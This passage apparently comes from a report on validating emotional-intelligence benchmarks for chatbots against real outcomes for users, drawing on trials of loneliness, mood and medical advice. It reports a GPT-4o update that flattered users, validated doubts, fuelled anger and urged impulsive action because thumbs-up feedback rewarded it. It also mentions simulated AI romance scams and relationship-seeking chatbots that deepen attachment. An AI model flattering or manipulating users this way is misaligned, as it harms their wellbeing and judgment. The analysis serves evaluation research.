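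The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that companies should get opt-in consent before using private messages to train AI. It also says dating-app users should be able to expect that nobody will share their conversations for a purpose they haven't agreed to. The second principle also covers using conversations to test a model.

For some questions, a simulation is more defensible than an experiment on real people, even if it is less realistic. In *Cheap Date?* (2026), John Francis, Jonathan Bright and John Gallacher used a synthetic online environment to test whether AI agents could run romance scams more cheaply than people. They found that moderately sized open-source models could cut the cost by more than 90%. Testing this on real daters would have meant trying to deceive people who were looking for a partner.

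Where real conversations are necessary, designers can ask for consent before the conversation and again after the participant has reread the transcript and knows what it reveals. They can also keep the transcripts on their own server and run the test for anyone who submits a model, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. But testing a commercial model usually means sending each transcript to the company that runs it, and AttuneBench's first round covered models from seven companies. The consent form should therefore list who will receive the conversation as well as who will publish it.

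## Checking whether a score predicts effects on users

A high AttuneBench score means that a model was good at predicting what 11 people felt and wanted. Someone choosing a chatbot usually wants to know whether it will leave its users better off, and as of December 2026, nobody appears to have shown that any emotional intelligence benchmark predicts this. The closest evidence is about people's preferences. EQ-Bench scores tracked votes on Chatbot Arena, and EIBench's ranking roughly matched the choices of 42 people who played the role of its users, but neither comparison included any follow-up after the conversation ended.

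### How to validate a score

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares benchmarks to intelligence tests. In both cases, a score supports a conclusion only under certain conditions, and whoever draws the conclusion should state them. Suppose a university wants to offer new students a chatbot and is comparing the candidates by their emotional intelligence scores. It could check whether those scores matter in four steps:

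1. State a claim that could turn out to be false. "This chatbot is emotionally intelligent" is too vague, but "students who use a higher-scoring chatbot will be less lonely after four weeks" can fail.
2. Choose an outcome measured outside the test. The students' own reports of loneliness would do. A model judge's opinion of the transcripts wouldn't, because that is another test of the chatbot. ImpactBench has this limit too, since Archiwaranguprok and colleagues score behaviour in simulated conversations and not effects on people.
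3. Assign students to chatbots at random, then see whether those with higher-scoring chatbots fare better. If students choose for themselves, a chatbot that attracts lonely people will look as though it makes them lonely.
4. Check whether a general ability score predicts the outcome just as well.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which examines tests of common sense, uses "criterion validity" for a score's link to an outside result and "incremental validity" for the information the score adds beyond general ability. A benchmark can have criterion validity without incremental validity.

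For example, suppose an emotional intelligence score and a general knowledge score each have a correlation of 0.7 with the students' outcomes. Either score alone accounts for 49% of the variation (0.7 squared). If the two scores have a correlation of 0.97 with each other, as EQ-Bench and MMLU did, using both accounts for 49.7%, so the emotional test adds almost nothing. If their correlation is only 0.6, using both accounts for 61%.

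A high correlation with general ability is therefore a warning, but outcome data are needed to determine whether a score predicts effects on users. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined whether scores on tests of economically useful work formed a separate group from general ability, and whether treating them separately improved predictions. It found opposite answers to the two questions. It recommends that anyone who calls a benchmark valid specify which kind of evidence they mean.

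The university also has to decide which outcome it cares about, and each has its own pitfalls:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | Ask the person straight after the conversation | Flattery can produce the same answer |
| Mood later | Repeat a short questionnaire over several weeks | Exams and holidays change moods too, so the trial needs a comparison group |
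| Dependence | Ask how upset they would be to lose the chatbot | Some attachment may be harmless |
| Harm | Record crises and decisions that people regret | Serious harm is rare, so a small trial may miss it |
| Seeking human help | Ask whom they turned to with their last problem | Some people have nobody to turn to |

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being chatbot for students, combined several of these. It measured mood and loneliness every two weeks, and also used established questionnaires on belonging, resilience and flourishing.

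### Preference, relief and benefit

The same reply can seem helpful or harmful depending on whether we measure how much a user likes it at first, how they feel afterwards or how they fare over several weeks. Suppose a student's flatmates go out without her, and she asks a chatbot whether they dislike her. If it says they were cruel, she likes the reply and feels better that evening, but then avoids them for a month. If it suggests asking them about it, she is irritated and sleeps badly, but learns the next day that they thought she was working.

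The first chatbot would score higher on a test that records her preference or her mood that night, and the second would score higher only in a later follow-up. The example is invented, but OpenAI has described a real case in which the immediate signals were misleading.

### How a flattering GPT-4o passed its checks

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch:

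| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of tasks | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version | These users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers chatting with the model | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process either. The company chose the good numbers over the testers' misgivings and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

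The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of rating. OpenAI believes this signal helped weaken the one that had kept sycophancy in check. If a model learns to flatter because people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that counts those ratings. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

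This is one episode, described by the company responsible, and neither account measures how users fared. The testers' unease was justified here, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. The episode does show that an update can do well on behavioural tests and satisfy users, yet have a fault serious enough for the company to withdraw it within days. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over such problems even when A/B results look good.

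### Feeling better after a message

Mood after a conversation is a better outcome to measure than preference, and chatbots often do well on it. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (July 2026) described five studies with 1,233 participants, published in the journal *Emotion*. The researchers compared messages by ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages by people, all responding to everyday situations such as missing a promotion, without telling participants which were which. The chatbots' messages were more supportive for anger and fear, and about equally good for sadness.

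The paper's preprint, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, gives details of the first four studies. In one study of 309 people, the chatbots' messages improved mood more than the human ones did. Another, of 196 people, found that acknowledging the person's feelings didn't explain the advantage. A further study of 188 people suggested that practical steps, such as a specific breathing technique, explained it instead.

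That result is a reason to doubt scoring guides based on intuition. Specific advice helped in these experiments, but FACET marked GPT-5 down for replying to a hurt wife with frameworks and options, and Huang and colleagues gave models credit for holding back advice. Both scoring choices seem sensible, and advice may work less well in a long conversation about a marriage than in these experiments, which used mild situations and standalone messages. We would need outcome data to tell where the scoring guides are right.

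The effect of support also depends on who receives it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI's short empathic replies were rated 0.55 standard deviations higher than human ones. At that gap, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated above a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. But in most of the underlying studies, people neither knew nor chose who was replying.

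Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, AI received clearly higher ratings than human strangers only from those who had wanted AI. A model judge's empathy scores for the AI's replies did not differ between people who had wanted AI and those who hadn't. Replies with similar empathy scores therefore received different ratings depending on users' preferences, which is another reason to assign users at random when validating a benchmark.

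### Trials that lasted several weeks

The best-known trial of longer use found that the kind of chatbot or conversation had little effect on users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with OpenAI and asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open topics.

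The March 2025 version of the paper reported differences so small that they would hardly matter to a user even if they were real. For example, people who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those with open topics. The revised version reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This could mean heavy use harms people, or that people whose lives are going badly use ChatGPT more. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), says 28 days may be too short to detect changes in well-being.

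Shi and colleagues later examined whom the same 981 people would choose to talk to about personal matters. The share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could pick both). Among those assigned personal topics, the shift was larger, from 31.6% to 43.2% for AI and from 82.6% to 72.3% for humans. Non-personal conversations made almost no difference.

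Many benchmarks reward the behaviour that accompanied this shift. When ChatGPT validated someone's feelings one standard deviation more often than average, their odds of choosing AI afterwards were 1.98 times as high. For a person with a 32% chance of choosing AI, that would mean a chance of about 48%. More frequent empathy was also associated with lower odds of choosing a human (0.55 times as high). The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, and people who share more problems will receive more sympathy. They also measured stated preferences rather than whom people actually called. Still, a designer who counts seeking human help as a good outcome shouldn't assume that more empathy always promotes it.

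#### Warmth that wears off

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did control the chatbot's behaviour. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, described feelings and tried to build a relationship. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

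In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings barely differed at any stage. But the relationship-seeking versions made people about 6 points sadder about conversations ending, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological and social health.

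A developer who tested these versions only once would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm ones later. The moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, so selecting for user ratings would also have selected for attachment. A chatbot could show emotional intelligence without seeking a relationship, for example by noticing that someone is grieving without claiming to have feelings of its own, but this trial doesn't show whether that would help.

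#### More empathy, but no less loneliness

The clearest mismatch between a chatbot's empathy and its effect on users comes from *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), which assigned 296 first-semester students to text a random fellow student, text a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

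*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the chatbot's messages nevertheless showed more empathy than the students'. Both kinds of conversation also eased bad moods immediately afterwards. A benchmark that scored the transcripts for empathy would have ranked the chatbot first, and a test of immediate mood might have done the same.

A fellow student has other advantages over a chatbot, such as being able to meet in person. A third of the paired students exchanged contact details to stay in touch, and the pairs had met briefly before they began texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also notes that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The trial therefore shows that empathy in a transcript can fail to predict loneliness, but it does not rule out that an empathic chatbot is better than a cold one.

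*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question. It compared more and less empathetic versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot over six weeks. Step counts tended to be higher with the more empathetic version, but the weekly differences weren't statistically significant, and 18 people dropped out. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

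Results also depend on the comparison and the product. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between people who used a companion chatbot for three weeks and people who played word games. In a six-week study described in the review of AI companions cited above, students given a chatbot designed for well-being improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who weren't given it. None of these trials tested whether a benchmark would have predicted the results.

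### What medical chatbots suggest

Medical researchers have compared the same models working alone, with simulated users and with real people, a comparison missing from research on emotional intelligence. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain scenarios such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

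| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned chatbot were better at naming conditions than people with one, and about as good at choosing an action. Models' scores on exam questions also predicted users' results poorly. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

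The simulated users also failed to predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated users scored 10 points higher on choosing an action, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. The simulated users were also too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

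Much of the problem arose during the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the first message left out necessary information. Models suggested a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but even then people often didn't include it in their answers.

Getting the full story is probably hard in emotional support too. People who are upset also leave out important details, and a chatbot that understands a complete vignette may do much worse when it has to ask for them. A simulated user with a full description of its character can also explain itself more clearly than a frightened person can.

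Other parts of the result may not carry over. Bean and colleagues' participants had to reach an answer that doctors had set, whereas a widow can feel comforted without remembering any particular suggestion. They were also playing patients, and the models date from 2024. Most importantly, the study used ten scenarios but only three models. That is enough to show that high scores don't guarantee good results for users, but too few models to tell whether a higher-scoring one would generally serve them better than a lower-scoring one.

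### Why 11 models are too few

Even if a leaderboard's creators collected outcomes for every model, they would rarely have enough models to settle the matter. Each model provides one pair of numbers, its score and its users' average outcome. The usual test of a correlation r across n models is:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

AttuneBench covers 11 models. With that many, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its t statistic exceeds 2.26. A correlation of 0.60 gives t = 0.60 × 3 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25, just below that threshold.

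| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

A true correlation of 0.5 would make a benchmark quite useful, but a study of 11 models would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it. A result that just reached significance would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.9. Comparing six subscores with five outcomes produces 30 correlations, of which one or two would be expected to look significant by chance.

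Recruiting more users doesn't solve this, because a trial with 100,000 people would measure each model's effect precisely but would still have only 11 pairs of scores and effects to compare. Showing that the benchmark improves on predictions from general ability alone is even harder. In the earlier example, where the second score raised the explained variation from 49% to 61%, the improvement wouldn't be statistically significant with 11 models.

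Varying one skill within a single chatbot would require fewer participants. GPT-5 held back advice much more when Huang and colleagues told it to listen. The university could randomly assign students to GPT-5 with or without that instruction and compare the two groups' loneliness a month later. It would need about 400 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect that might still be worthwhile. Testing 11 chatbots with groups of that size would take over 4,000 students.

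*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) recommends opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, and tests of whether repeated use increases regret, entrenches a belief or deepens reliance. The university could include all of these in the same trial, but the trial still couldn't rule out rare harm. If the chatbot seriously harmed one student in 1,000, a trial of 800 would have about a 45% chance of including no cases.
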